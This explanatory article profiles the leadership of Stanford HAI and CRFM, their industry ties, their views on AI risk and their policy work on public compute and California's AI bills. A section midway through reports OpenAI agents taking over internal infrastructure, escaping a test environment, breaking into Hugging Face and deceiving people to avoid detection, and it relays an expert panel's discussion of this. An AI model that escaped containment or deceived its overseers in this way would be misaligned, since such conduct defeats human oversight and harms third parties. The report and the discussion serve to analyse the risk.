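# The Leaders of Stanford HAI and the Center for Research on Foundation Models

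## Who has led the two organizations since 2019

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) is a research and teaching institute that also advises governments on AI. The Stanford computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Chris Manning and James Landay founded it in 2019 with John Etchemendy, the university's former provost. The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) is part of HAI and opened in August 2021. Percy Liang, another Stanford computer scientist, directs it.

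HAI takes its name from the view that AI should augment people, not replace them. It runs a Congressional Boot Camp on AI for policymakers and produces the AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). Stanford HAI (2023) reported that Li and Rob Reich, who works on the ethics of technology at HAI, met President Biden in 2023. Li briefed the UN Security Council in December 2024 and opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill of that year.

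When CRFM opened, Stanford HAI's *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021) defined foundation models as models "trained on broad data at scale" that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. One of its examples was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published for anyone to download and run, with or without the data and code used to produce them. Existential risk here means the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

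### Li, Etchemendy and Landay

CRFM has had one director. HAI's leadership is harder to follow, because three of the founders have held the top title in different combinations.

| | Fei-Fei Li | John Etchemendy | James Landay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Co-director | Co-director | Co-founder |
| February 2025 | Co-director, on leave from her professorship | Co-director | Acting co-director |
| May 2026 | Founding director, advisor to Stanford's president, co-chair of HAI's advisory council | Senior fellow and advisor | Director |

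Li was already known for ImageNet, a database of labeled images that helped set off the deep-learning boom of 2012. She ran Stanford's AI Lab from 2013 to 2018. From January 2017 to September 2018, she was on sabbatical at Google as a vice president and as chief scientist for AI at its cloud business, according to Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li* page. HAI opened the following year with Li as one of its two directors.

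Etchemendy, a philosopher, brought knowledge of how the university works. Landay's field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. TU Wien DIGHUM's undated biography *James A. Landay* lists him as vice director of HAI, a title he presumably held in the institute's early years.

Landay, now the only director of Stanford HAI, was acting co-director before Etchemendy left the post. In February 2025, the institute's *Leadership* page listed Etchemendy and Li as co-directors, with "On Leave" beside Li's professorship, and Landay as "Denning Co-Director (Acting)". The page doesn't identify whom Landay was acting for, but it was presumably Li, since Etchemendy was still in post.

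Li had gone to start a company, World Labs. *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'* (Dina, 2026) reported that she founded it at the start of 2024, and the trade blog Cloud Wars described her absence at the time as a two-year leave. If the leave began when she founded the company, it expired in early 2026.

Landay may not have been promoted from acting co-director to full co-director, since the two titles may have been used loosely for the same job. Several documents from the same winter omit the word "acting". The Stanford Daily's *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024), published that November, describes Landay as a co-director. In a January 2025 press release, Stanford HAI named three co-directors without qualifying any of their titles. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists Landay as "Denning Co-Director and Faculty Director of Research".

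The move to sole director is easier to date, though only to within a few months. A news item on Stanford HAI's *James Landay* page still called Landay a co-director on December 30, 2025, and HAI used the same title for Li on February 11, 2026. On May 4 HAI announced that Landay was "continuing as Denning Director" of an enlarged institute. Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), an interview published the same day, introduced him as HAI's "newly appointed director". Either he took sole charge between February 11 and May 4, or he took it when the institute was enlarged, in which case "continuing" refers to the Denning title he had previously shared. The February date deserves some caution, because captions under news links are weak evidence of a formal title. Etchemendy gave up his co-directorship between February 2025 and May 2026.

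In short, Landay first stood in for Li while Etchemendy stayed on, and then both of the original directors moved aside.

### The merger with Stanford Data Science

HAI grew by merging with Stanford Data Science, a separate university initiative that Emmanuel Candès, a mathematician and statistician, had launched and led. Guido Imbens, an economist, directed Stanford Data Science in its last year and ran the transition with Landay and Li. The combined institute kept HAI's name.

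HAI and Stanford Data Science each had resources the other lacked. HAI had a network of more than 400 scholars, a corporate affiliates program and $60 million in cumulative grant funding, by its own count. Stanford Data Science had a high-performance computing cluster called Marlowe, fellowships for young researchers, and centers in fields such as astrophysics, neuroscience and sustainability. Candès became an associate director of the new HAI, responsible for computing resources.

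Landay's main reason for the change was the pace of AI. He told Stanford HAI that the founders had bet in 2019 that AI would matter a great deal but had not foreseen how fast it would move, and that much less time was left to shape it for the public good. He also argued that research on healthcare delivery, the formation of the cosmos or school systems needs large, often sensitive datasets and people who can run machine learning on them at scale. Few university labs have both. Landay wants to replace the usual group of about five people with teams of 20 to 30, which would include research engineers, data scientists, designers and program managers as well as professors and students, an approach he calls "team science at scale".

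The idea predated the merger. In December 2025, Li, Etchemendy, Landay, Imbens and four colleagues answered a request for advice from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy by urging the federal government to support "team science" as a new model for academic research. Five months later, Stanford reorganized itself along those lines. The official reasons for the merger are more credible than such reasons usually are because they match what the same people had argued in public when no new title depended on it.

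Li took on two new jobs in the merger. She co-chairs HAI's advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford. Hennessy told Stanford HAI that the council would offer an outside perspective and help "identify and secure the resources" that the institute needs. Li is also special advisor on AI to Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, a job that covers research, partnerships, education and student careers in all seven of Stanford's schools. She kept the titles of founding director and senior fellow.

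### Liang, Bommasani, Wald and the associate directors

In 2021, a handful of companies held most of the computing power and engineering skill needed to train foundation models, and they often did not release the data or code others needed to reproduce their work. CRFM began as a response, and Stanford HAI gave it the task of building open tools for training and evaluating these models so that more people could criticize and improve them. More than 175 researchers from over ten departments joined. Liang, then an associate professor, said the center would both study and build foundation models, with economists, lawyers and philosophers working alongside computer scientists.

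Rishi Bommasani was the first author of the long report on foundation models that accompanied the launch. He is also listed first, ahead of HAI's directors, on the December 2025 advice to the White House.

Russell Wald runs HAI day to day as executive director, a title he held by February 2025. He was the institute's first director of policy, created its congressional boot camp and became deputy director in November 2023. According to the Singapore FinTech Festival's speaker biography, *Russell Wald*, his job covers research, education, finance, communications, industry programs and policy. He therefore oversees both HAI's relations with companies and its advice to governments.

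Twelve faculty associate directors share the leadership with Landay and Wald, by the list on Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* page in late November 2026. Four of them work closest to public policy:

- Daniel Ho, a law professor, helped turn the idea of a national computing resource for AI research into a proposal before Congress.
- Rob Reich works on ethics and technology, and has pressed for a code of conduct for AI developers.
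- Amy Zegart, of the Hoover Institution, studies intelligence agencies and political risk.
- Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

The other eight come from across the university. Russ Altman and Chiara Sabatti work on biomedical data, Emma Brunskill on computer science and Candès on statistics. Ramesh Johari works in management science and Mykel Kochenderfer in aeronautics. Risa Wechsler is an astrophysicist, and Ge Wang designs software for music.

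These posts rotate. Zegart and Wang joined in November 2023 for three years. Ho and Reich stepped down at the same time to become senior fellows, but have since returned. Manning, the fourth founder, is not among the twelve, although his entry in the same directory still lists him as an associate director.

### World Labs, AMD and Li's Stanford posts

World Labs builds world models, AI systems that learn how objects look and move in three-dimensional space. They train on data such as video, while language models train mainly on text. Li was the company's chief executive, with Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall as co-founders. World Labs raised $1 billion in February 2026 from investors including the rival chipmakers AMD and Nvidia.

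On September 28, 2026, AMD agreed to buy World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's physical AI startup, for $8.2 billion in stock (Oreskovic, 2026). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had been an early investor in World Labs, and the two companies' engineers had worked together since 2025 on training and running its models on AMD's chips. In its announcement, World Labs (2026) promised an "open AI ecosystem" from hardware to "widely accessible open models". HAI's leaders use similar language about university research.

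AMD completed the purchase on November 16. Li is now AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist and reports to Su, according to *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (Gioino, 2026).

She is still at Stanford. In late November, after the deal had closed, Stanford HAI listed her as founding director and as Sequoia Professor of Computer Science. The professorship was no longer marked "On Leave," as it had been in 2025 when she was running World Labs. The entry gives only those two titles, so it doesn't show whether she still advises Levin or co-chairs the advisory council. It also doesn't include terms for combining a professorship with an executive post at a chipmaker, or any conflict-of-interest rules that apply to her.

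A conflict of interest would matter most in Li's two advisory posts, since the title of founding director carries honor but little evident power. As an advisor on partnerships, she could end up weighing in on a deal between Stanford and either AMD or Nvidia. The council helps secure resources for an institute with its own computing cluster, so it is bound to discuss chips eventually. HAI has also pressed Congress to pay for computing power for academic researchers, and AMD sells the hardware that such a program would buy. None of this is evidence that Li has acted improperly, and her support for public computing predates her job at AMD by years. Because of these overlaps, though, the terms of her two roles ought to be public, especially whether she recuses herself from decisions that affect her employer.

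### Industry money and outside jobs

Li has the largest of several ties between the two organizations and the industry they study. Companies pay to join HAI's affiliates program. Donors have paid for endowed professorships, graduate fellowships and research grants, and HAI credits them with much of its capacity. In January 2025 HAI hired Yejin Choi, a leading researcher on language and common sense in AI, to a chair named for the Dieter Schwarz Foundation. She was then a senior director at Nvidia, which HAI named in the headline of its announcement. Liang co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for training and running open models.

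Such ties are a concern because officials who turn to a university expect advice from people with no stake in the outcome, and some of these people have one. Liang's position is the most delicate after Li's, since he argues for open models as a scholar and co-founded a business that benefits when open models do well. That doesn't make his arguments wrong, and he may well have started the company because he already believed them. But a legislator who reads his work on openness should know about both roles.

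Landay has given something like a reply, at least about the affiliates. He told The Stanford Daily in 2024 that the program lets HAI influence companies, which learn its point of view "while they also help fund research at Stanford". He didn't address the possibility that the companies could also influence HAI.

His second answer, from the time of the merger, is stronger. He said that Stanford's researchers publish in open forums and share their code and data, and that this is what separates universities from the companies at the frontier. This openness does protect against biased results, because outsiders could check the data and find the fault if a sponsor influenced a result. It offers much less protection against bias in the choice of questions, because nobody can check a study that a cautious researcher decided not to start.

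HAI and CRFM have, however, criticized the industry. In October 2023 CRFM's researchers helped publish an index that graded ten large developers on how much they disclose about their models, and Stanford HAI described the result as "an alarming lack of transparency". A year later Landay said publicly that companies resist disclosing their training data partly because secrecy shields them from copyright lawsuits. HAI would probably have said less on both occasions if it had feared losing corporate income.

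Landay has also raised a concern about the institute's location. He told Stanford HAI that human-centered AI should grow out of work with diverse communities and not amount to "exporting a Silicon Valley worldview". He proposes partnerships with universities in Asia, the Middle East and Europe, some of which have begun. These would widen the range of people HAI listens to but would not change its dependence on nearby donors and companies.

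## Human-centered AI and the leaders' views of AI risk

In an interview for McKinsey's *The case for human-centered AI*, James Landay said that whether an AI system is human-centered depends on how people design and evaluate it and whom they involve, not only on whether it serves a school or a hospital. In his view, a team that tries to improve healthcare in a "technology-centered way" is less likely to succeed.

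HAI's leaders hold that AI should augment people, that an AI system's values are those of the people who build and use it, and that designers should weigh the effects on users, communities and society from the start. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Li treats augmentation as a goal rather than a forecast. In 凤凰网's *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), an edited Chinese transcript of a podcast she recorded before AMD agreed to buy her company, she asks the public to drop the word "replace" and think of AI as enhancing people, which is at least what she hopes it will do. She calls AI a means to a good society in which everyone can flourish. Mass layoffs wouldn't refute this hope, because they would only show that employers had ignored it.

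The claim about values matters more for the argument over risk. The title of Afifi-Sabet's *'Tools don't have independent values — their values are human values'* (2026) uses Li's wording, which can mean two things. One is that people remain responsible for whatever a tool does, which is a sensible moral claim. The other is that a tool will pursue only what its makers or users want. This factual claim is doubtful for systems that developers train on data instead of programming line by line. Landay told McKinsey that researchers aren't sure why language models make up facts, and that society is going to build on models whose properties "we don't fully understand".

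### Landay's step from users to society

Landay became known for his work in user-centered design. Designers using this method study what users need and can do, then improve the product by repeatedly testing it with them. Stanford HAI quotes Landay's colleague Bernstein as saying that his approach became "the dominant method for designing interactive systems of all kinds". Landay now wants to amend the method. According to MBZUAI's *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future* (2025), his reason is that AI systems have many more side effects than earlier software, including on people who never use them.

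He would add two levels. Community-centered design involves the affected communities early in a project, as Stanford HAI's *“AI For Good” Isn’t Good Enough* (2024) explains. Society-centered design considers what will happen if the product succeeds and spreads.

Landay's example, from Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022), is the self-driving car. At the user level, designers decide what the console should display, given the needs and abilities of the person in the car. At the community level, they have to make the car work with cyclists, pedestrians and other people outside it. At the level of society, they consult transportation experts. Landay cited a Texas study whose researchers predicted that self-driving cars would worsen congestion, because more people would move farther from work and commute in. He then asked whether the resources should go to public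 transportation instead, so analysis at this level can lead to advice against building the product at all.

At the same 2022 conference, Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University described what can happen when a company skips the community level. Her team studied automation in hospitality with the labor union Unite Here. One casino had replaced its bartenders with automated systems. Its cocktail servers complained that the machines were slow and made poor drinks. The servers had to send in smaller orders, and they earned fewer tips.

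Landay thinks problems like this arise because companies usually leave ethical checks to safety or responsible-AI teams that see a product shortly before release, when the incentive to ship is strong and the team lacks the "social capital" to stop it. He would put social scientists, humanists and ethicists on the product team from the start. He cites computer vision systems that couldn't recognize Black women as evidence. The fault wasn't hard to fix, but companies found it only after release, when critics publicly shamed them.

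That argument is good for familiar kinds of error, which a team can catch early, but weaker for harms that nobody on the team can foresee, however varied the team is. The method is also new. In May 2025 Landay said the field was "in the really early days of finding the right design processes", and a year later he told Stanford HAI that the merged institute still had to develop the tools for community- and society-centered design.

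### Li on existential risk

By September 2026, the debate about AI risk extended well beyond design. PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) described new warnings from inside the industry that advanced AI could escape human control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for slower development of frontier models. On September 22, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the existential threat from AI was a hoax.

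Li spoke to Bloomberg Television that same day and joined neither camp. 凤凰网's *李飞飞谈AI安全* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, gives her reasoning, which comes to this:

1. Any existential risk from AI depends in the end on how people choose to develop, govern and use it.
2. The same principle applies to electricity, steam engines and modern transport, where societies have had to balance benefits against physical safety.
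3. People hold the power over technology and must stay in control of it, because human dignity, autonomy and responsibility are at stake.
4. A company's own researchers can measure the abilities and safety of a single model, but their work can't replace broader standards.
5. Independent bodies and public institutions such as universities should therefore set the benchmarks, while industry and government share responsibility.

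The proposal for independent benchmarks depends only on the point about companies testing themselves, so a reader could accept it without holding any view on extinction. The opening premise is true but resolves little of the disagreement, because Amodei and Altman could agree with it. A call to slow down is a call for people to choose differently. The comparison with steam engines matters more to the argument. It suggests that societies can manage AI as they managed earlier machines, by learning from accidents, but this holds only if the accidents stay small enough to learn from.

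Her proposal also depends on AI evaluation, a field with serious problems. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, while many questions remained about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Public benchmarks would help with independence because developers would no longer choose the tests, but they wouldn't by themselves improve the science.

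Li spoke more sharply a month earlier, in an interview for Bloomberg's program The Circuit. She criticized Silicon Valley's talk of human extinction and of machines ruling humanity, without naming a company or an executive. According to 小小 (2026), in *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕*, she thinks such talk distracts from real policy work, and that anyone who claims to know better than everyone else what is best for humanity is dangerous. She wants to base AI governance on science and let more people decide AI's future, rather than stop AI.

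She also didn't attribute the public's unease to ignorance. She said AI gives people dignity and agency when it lets them do something they couldn't do before, and removes both when it is about to take their jobs. She sometimes blames herself because she feels that people in her field have communicated badly. Amodei, answering a similar question a few days earlier, denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause of public fear and said the industry deserved more criticism for failing to deliver the benefits it had promised.

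Li's account of public unease is persuasive, but her complaint about distraction is less so. In September, fear of losing control of AI helped put safety testing in the news, and Li got to argue on television for independent benchmarks partly because other people had warned about that risk.

### Li and Etchemendy on sentience

Etchemendy's contribution to the debate is more philosophical. In the May 2024 TIME article *No, Today’s AI Isn’t Sentient. Here’s How We Know*, he and Li argued that language models have no subjective experiences. They began by connecting sentience to existential risk. According to what they called the most prominent position, a sentient AI could endanger humanity because it "might develop its own hopes and desires", which could clash with ours.

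They criticized the argument from self-report. When a person says "I'm hungry", we believe it. A language model can also produce reports of experiences, and according to the argument, we therefore have the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion.

Li and Etchemendy replied that the evidence in the two cases is very different. When a person says they are hungry, we believe them because of the words and perhaps a grumbling stomach, because nothing contradicts the report (they haven't just eaten five courses), and above all because they have a body like ours. With a language model, we have only the words. It has no stomach, so it can't be hungry, just as it can't have a pain in a toe it doesn't have.

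They then generalized that all sensations, from pain to seeing red to falling in love, result from physiological states. A language model has no such states, they argued, so it can't be sentient. When it produces "I am hungry", it is only generating a probable continuation of its prompt, and with another prompt it would produce "I am *not* hungry". They concluded that larger language models wouldn't be sentient either.

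The first half of the argument is strong. A model trained on human writing would produce sentences about hunger whether or not it felt anything, so its reports are poor evidence. The main objection is that, although hunger may well require a stomach, it doesn't follow that every experience requires a body, which is the point in dispute. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of, would reject that premise outright. The toe is also a risky example, since people who have lost a foot sometimes feel real pain in the missing toes. Li and Etchemendy could answer that phantom pain still needs a nervous system that once served a foot, but this would move the requirement from the body part to the processing of signals, which helps the functionalist case.

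Li's later wording is more cautious and much easier to defend than "it cannot be sentient". On the 2026 podcast, she described consciousness as a continuum from awareness through free will to agency, and said she hadn't seen clear evidence that any model has the awareness humans have. She said that mathematics is enough to explain the behavior she sees, and that awareness has a lot to do with having a body.

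The essay has less bearing on AI risk than its opening suggests, because a system doesn't need feelings to cause harm. Li and Etchemendy's own example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that could beat the world chess champion but "would not have the sense to stop playing" if the room caught fire. It pursued a goal effectively, but it experienced nothing and would not have stopped when it should. Many people who worry about losing control of AI are worried about roughly that combination in much more capable systems.

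### The harms Landay names

Landay worries mostly about harms that have already happened or that follow from how companies work now. In the McKinsey interview, he named AI that invents facts, vision systems that fail people of color, and a few large corporations controlling the main models, none of which involves a system that people can no longer stop.

As remedies, he wants design processes that include more of the people affected, and ethics lessons throughout the computing curriculum, an idea Stanford borrowed from Harvard. For harm that comes from bad intentions or a major mistake, he wants law and policy to ensure that misuse "carries a cost".

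His sense of urgency had grown by the time of the merger in May 2026, but the kind of danger he described hadn't obviously changed. He argued that code, data and models should be open because nobody can tell whether a system is safe or harmful without knowing what is in it. That argument addresses concealment by companies but not concealment by the AI system itself, which his colleagues were discussing four months later.

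### Reich and Ganguli on the Hugging Face break-in

Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, reported in *A secret AI framework won't work* that OpenAI's agents had coordinated and taken over some of the company's internal infrastructure. Weeks later, agents reached outside their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They appeared to collude and even to sacrifice themselves for the task. They also seemed aware that humans might detect them, and acted deceptively.

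HAI devoted the first discussion in a new series to the episode, with Russell Wald as moderator. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, its account of the event, appeared on September 22, the day of Li's Bloomberg interview. The three panelists picked out different things:

- Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, said researchers already knew that models exploit shortcuts to satisfy an objective. What was new to her was the scale, with hundreds of agents working together over an extended period.
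- Surya Ganguli, an applied physicist and HAI senior fellow, said that groups of models can develop "whole new emergent properties" that single models lack. He expects monitoring to become more important, and suggested that the subject may need a new physics of agents.
- Rob Reich, the political philosopher among HAI's associate directors, worried less about coordination than about what looked like deliberate deception in the forensic reports by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups. Since no mature science explains how frontier models behave, he said, "we have genuine cause for concern".

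The panel's remedies included independent testing, transparency, public oversight, safety-first design and far more spending on research into how AI behaves. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) spoke about his work at the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body for evaluating advanced models.

Reich and Ganguli's policy proposals are compatible with Li's, since both include independent testing. But Li looks for the danger first in what people choose to do with AI, while Reich and Ganguli look first at systems whose behavior people can't yet explain.

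### Does the position underrate loss of control?

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, said in November 2026 that "we're racing towards huge dangers", which CBS News used as its headline. A critic who shares his view can agree with Li that the risk depends on human choices, but point out that people may be unable to reverse some of them. AI may also be harder to inspect than a steam engine, since the OpenAI agents apparently tried to hide their actions.

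The break-in is also a problem for Li's remedy in particular, because the agents got out during a test. A benchmark is useful only if the test environment contains the model and the model behaves the same way inside it as outside. The episode casts doubt on both conditions, and an independent examiner would face the same difficulties as the company.

The best reply on Li's behalf is that her premise keeps the blame on OpenAI, which built the agents and failed to contain them. If everyone describes the break-in as the AI's decision, the company escapes much of that blame. The public standards she prefers also give governments something they can act on now, unlike a general warning about extinction, which doesn't specify what a bill should contain.

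This reply works as a defense of Li's policy, but it doesn't justify calling the larger worry a distraction, particularly when two senior members of her own institute, neither of them selling a frontier model, looked at the evidence and were alarmed. Li says that people must stay in control, which is the right aim, but the critics are asking what happens if they can't. That criticism is fair, because HAI's founders have thought more about who should take part in designing and testing AI than about what anyone should do when a system fails the test.

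### Does "human-centered" rule anything out?

Other critics could make the opposite complaint, that the term is too vague to exclude any product. They could cite HAI's annual report for 2025, in which the institute commits itself to "human-centered uses of AI" with benefits that are "broadly shared". It's hard to think of an AI company that would object.

People who use the term also disagree about what falls under it. Ben Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist and a leading advocate of human-centered AI, wants to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency". In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he contrasts this with visions of humanoid robots and driverless cars that relieve people of their roles. Li, by contrast, told The Circuit that robotics would be one of the most important revolutions in the history of industry and that the $6 billion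 invested in humanoid robots was too little. She imagines robots as partners. Still, a robot that can load a dishwasher or fetch a parcel can also do somebody's paid job, and the word "augment" doesn't make clear whether robots will help people or replace them.

In 2018, Li called weaponized AI contrary to her principles. Gioino reported in November 2026 that she now says war has always used the latest tools. Predicting that AI will be used in war doesn't mean endorsing it, and she may dislike the prospect as much as ever. But her principles seemed to exclude something definite in 2018, and it's now less clear what they exclude.

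The best answer to this complaint is that human-centered AI is a method people can use to reach definite judgments about particular cases. Forlizzi compared how Amazon and UPS monitor their delivery drivers. Amazon more often lets an algorithm manage them, which she said has led to questionable firings. At UPS, people review the data and drivers have a process for raising grievances. The technology is similar, but only UPS's use of it passes as human-centered. Shneiderman is blunter, and says of systems that aren't reliable, safe and trustworthy, "shut it down".

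The charge goes too far if it means that human-centered AI has no content. But the method lacks a threshold for how much harm is too much, and a person with the authority to apply it. Landay's car example came close to supplying a threshold. He predicted worse traffic and less livable cities and had a better use for the money, but he still left the matter as a question.

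## Policy based on evidence: public compute, Congress and California

HAI's leaders have clearer views on how a legislature should decide what to limit. They want AI law to rest on evidence of what AI systems do, and they want universities to supply much of that evidence. In March 2025, Stanford CRFM, Stanford RegLab and Stanford HAI (2025) made "evidence-based AI policy" one of four priorities in their joint advice to the White House.

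"Evidence" can mean harm that has already happened, or anything that gives good reason to expect harm, such as a laboratory test or a well-supported forecast. A legislature that accepts only past harm as evidence has to wait for the damage before it acts. Accepting forecasts would let it act sooner, but a forecast may be wrong.

### A national research cloud

Academics can't supply much evidence about frontier models without the computing power to study them. In late 2019, Li and Etchemendy called on the federal government to create a National Research Cloud, according to Stanford RegLab. Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* recounts that they enlisted the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to support the idea and pressed Congress to set up a task force. The cloud would give academics affordable computing and secure access to government data, such as Medicare records. Etchemendy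 said in Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) that for a researcher at a college in a state like Kansas, "there's no way for you to ...".

HAI scholars wrote in The Hill to answer the plan's critics. Some feared that it would make large technology companies more powerful. Others thought the government should leave the job to those companies, which could give academics credits for commercial cloud services.

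Congress created the task force through a defense authorization act, and Li served on it in 2021 and 2022. Meanwhile, Stanford offered a law school course on designing the cloud, and its students and teachers wrote a blueprint for the task force. In its final report of January 2023, the task force estimated that the National AI Research Resource, as the cloud was now called, would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

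The country got something smaller, a pilot that the National Science Foundation (NSF) began in January 2024 with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot has supported more than 500 research projects and 5,000 students, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*. It was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reported that NSF was making the resource permanent and opening an operations center to run it. NSF planned to spend $35 million a year on the center for up to five years, according to Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025).

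That is about a twelfth of the yearly sum the task force had in mind. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the center coordinates the organizations that provide computing and data rather than buying all the computing itself. But the difference explains why the program still relies on company partners, and it lends some support to the early critics of big technology companies. A scholar can criticize OpenAI while using computing time that OpenAI helped provide, but a program meant to make academics less dependent on industry shouldn't need industry's goodwill.

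Legislation has moved slowly too. On April 29, 2026, four senators from both parties reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would write the resource into law. AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists no later action. A draft federal AI bill from the Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026) also has a section on the resource. Passing either bill wouldn't guarantee new money. The Computing Research Association warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that without appropriations, NSF would have to pay for the program out of its existing budget, at the expense of other research.

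### The boot camp and the AI Index

Wald has worked on getting evidence to the people who write laws. With Amy Zegart and Herb Lin, he founded Stanford's first congressional boot camp in 2014. The AI version began in 2022 and drew 24 congressional staffers that year, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, according to LegiStorm.

Stanford HAI's booklet for August 2026, *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists 24 staffers. They are a tiny part of the congressional workforce, but some were well placed, including the aide who handles AI for Representative Jay Obernolte and the chief clerk of the Senate Appropriations Committee.

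Over three days, they attended 15 sessions on subjects such as data, chips, healthcare, energy, national security and AI agents. One session was about making AI safe and robust, and Rishi Bommasani, Deborah Raji and Rob Reich led another on governance. Neither catastrophic risk nor loss of control appeared in a session title, though speakers may well have raised both.

The choice of speakers and subjects matters because staffers with little time will get much of their picture of AI from them. At the keynote dinner, Wald moderated a conversation between Li, Condoleezza Rice and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Li was then running World Labs, so two of the three guests led AI companies. In their welcome note, Landay, Li and Wald promised "evidenced-based insights" and then argued that American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research. They may be right, but they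 were asking for money while also supplying the evidence.

HAI's AI Index reaches far more people. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, started it in 2017 with Brynjolfsson, Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. Perrault now co-chairs its steering committee with Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. In January, Stanford HAI (2026) announced that Etchemendy had left the committee and that Shoham was still a member.

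The Index's 2023 edition counted 32 significant machine-learning models from industry in the previous year and three from universities. Public compute is supposed to correct this imbalance. HAI promises "unbiased, rigorously vetted" data. The Index's committee includes Clark, now at Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google, so people from two leading developers help oversee a survey of their own industry.

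### Li's case against SB 1047

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut the models down. It would also have made developers liable for catastrophic harms, according to Lawfare.

Li criticized the bill that August in a column for Fortune. She argued that it would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models, although nobody can foresee every use. She said the shutdown requirement would discourage programmers from building on open models that someone else might switch off. Academic research would also suffer, she argued, because universities rely on open models. She also objected that the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes while setting an arbitrary threshold based on computing power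 and training cost.

Wiener answered critics of the bill by pointing out that it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. He said developers who tested their models and took reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe had little to fear from the liability rules. He also said developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they still controlled.

The last of these replies answers the worry about programmers losing the models they had downloaded. It doesn't fully answer the worry about universities, which was Li's best point, because a company that feared a lawsuit could decide not to release its weights at all. Her complaint about bias and deepfakes was weaker, since a bill about catastrophes needn't cover every other harm, and California's legislators were dealing with deepfakes in separate bills.

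Li's premises about innovation and open models were also forecasts. California had never had such a law, so nobody had observed its effect on open models or academic research. Li could reasonably draw on what she knew about programmers and universities, but people who feared catastrophic misuse were reasoning in much the same way. If a legislature must wait for evidence before it believes a forecast of disaster, it should treat a forecast of lost innovation with similar caution. Li also had a possible commercial interest through World Labs.

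Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. According to Davis Polk, he wrote that it did not take into account whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said California shouldn't settle for a solution that wasn't "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a passage the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted.

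### The California report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Li to help work out what should replace the bill. She co-led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to the group's *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). Bommasani was one of the two lead writers.

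*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues published in June 2025, was more open to forecasts than Newsom's veto message might suggest. It counted simulations, modeling and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. The draft had already warned of "potentially irreversible harms", CalMatters reported.

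They also drew a lesson from cigarette companies, which knew about the dangers of smoking long before the public did and kept that knowledge to themselves. If AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, a legislature that waits for evidence depends on those companies to provide it. The report therefore focused on getting information from them. It endorsed no particular bill and avoided the most divisive parts of SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement.

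Wiener rebuilt another bill, SB 53, around these recommendations in July 2025. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

| | The report's recommendation | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers publish information on risks, safeguards, cybersecurity and testing before release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and developers publish a report with each new frontier model |
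| Independent evaluation | Outsiders test models, with legal protection for those who do so in good faith | Large developers describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an audit |
| Whistleblowers | Legislators consider protecting reports of danger as well as lawbreaking, and covering contractors | The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
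| Incident reporting | Developers must report, and users may | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent, and the public can report too |
| Thresholds | Legislators fit each threshold to its purpose, and combine computing power with other measures | The law applies above 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |

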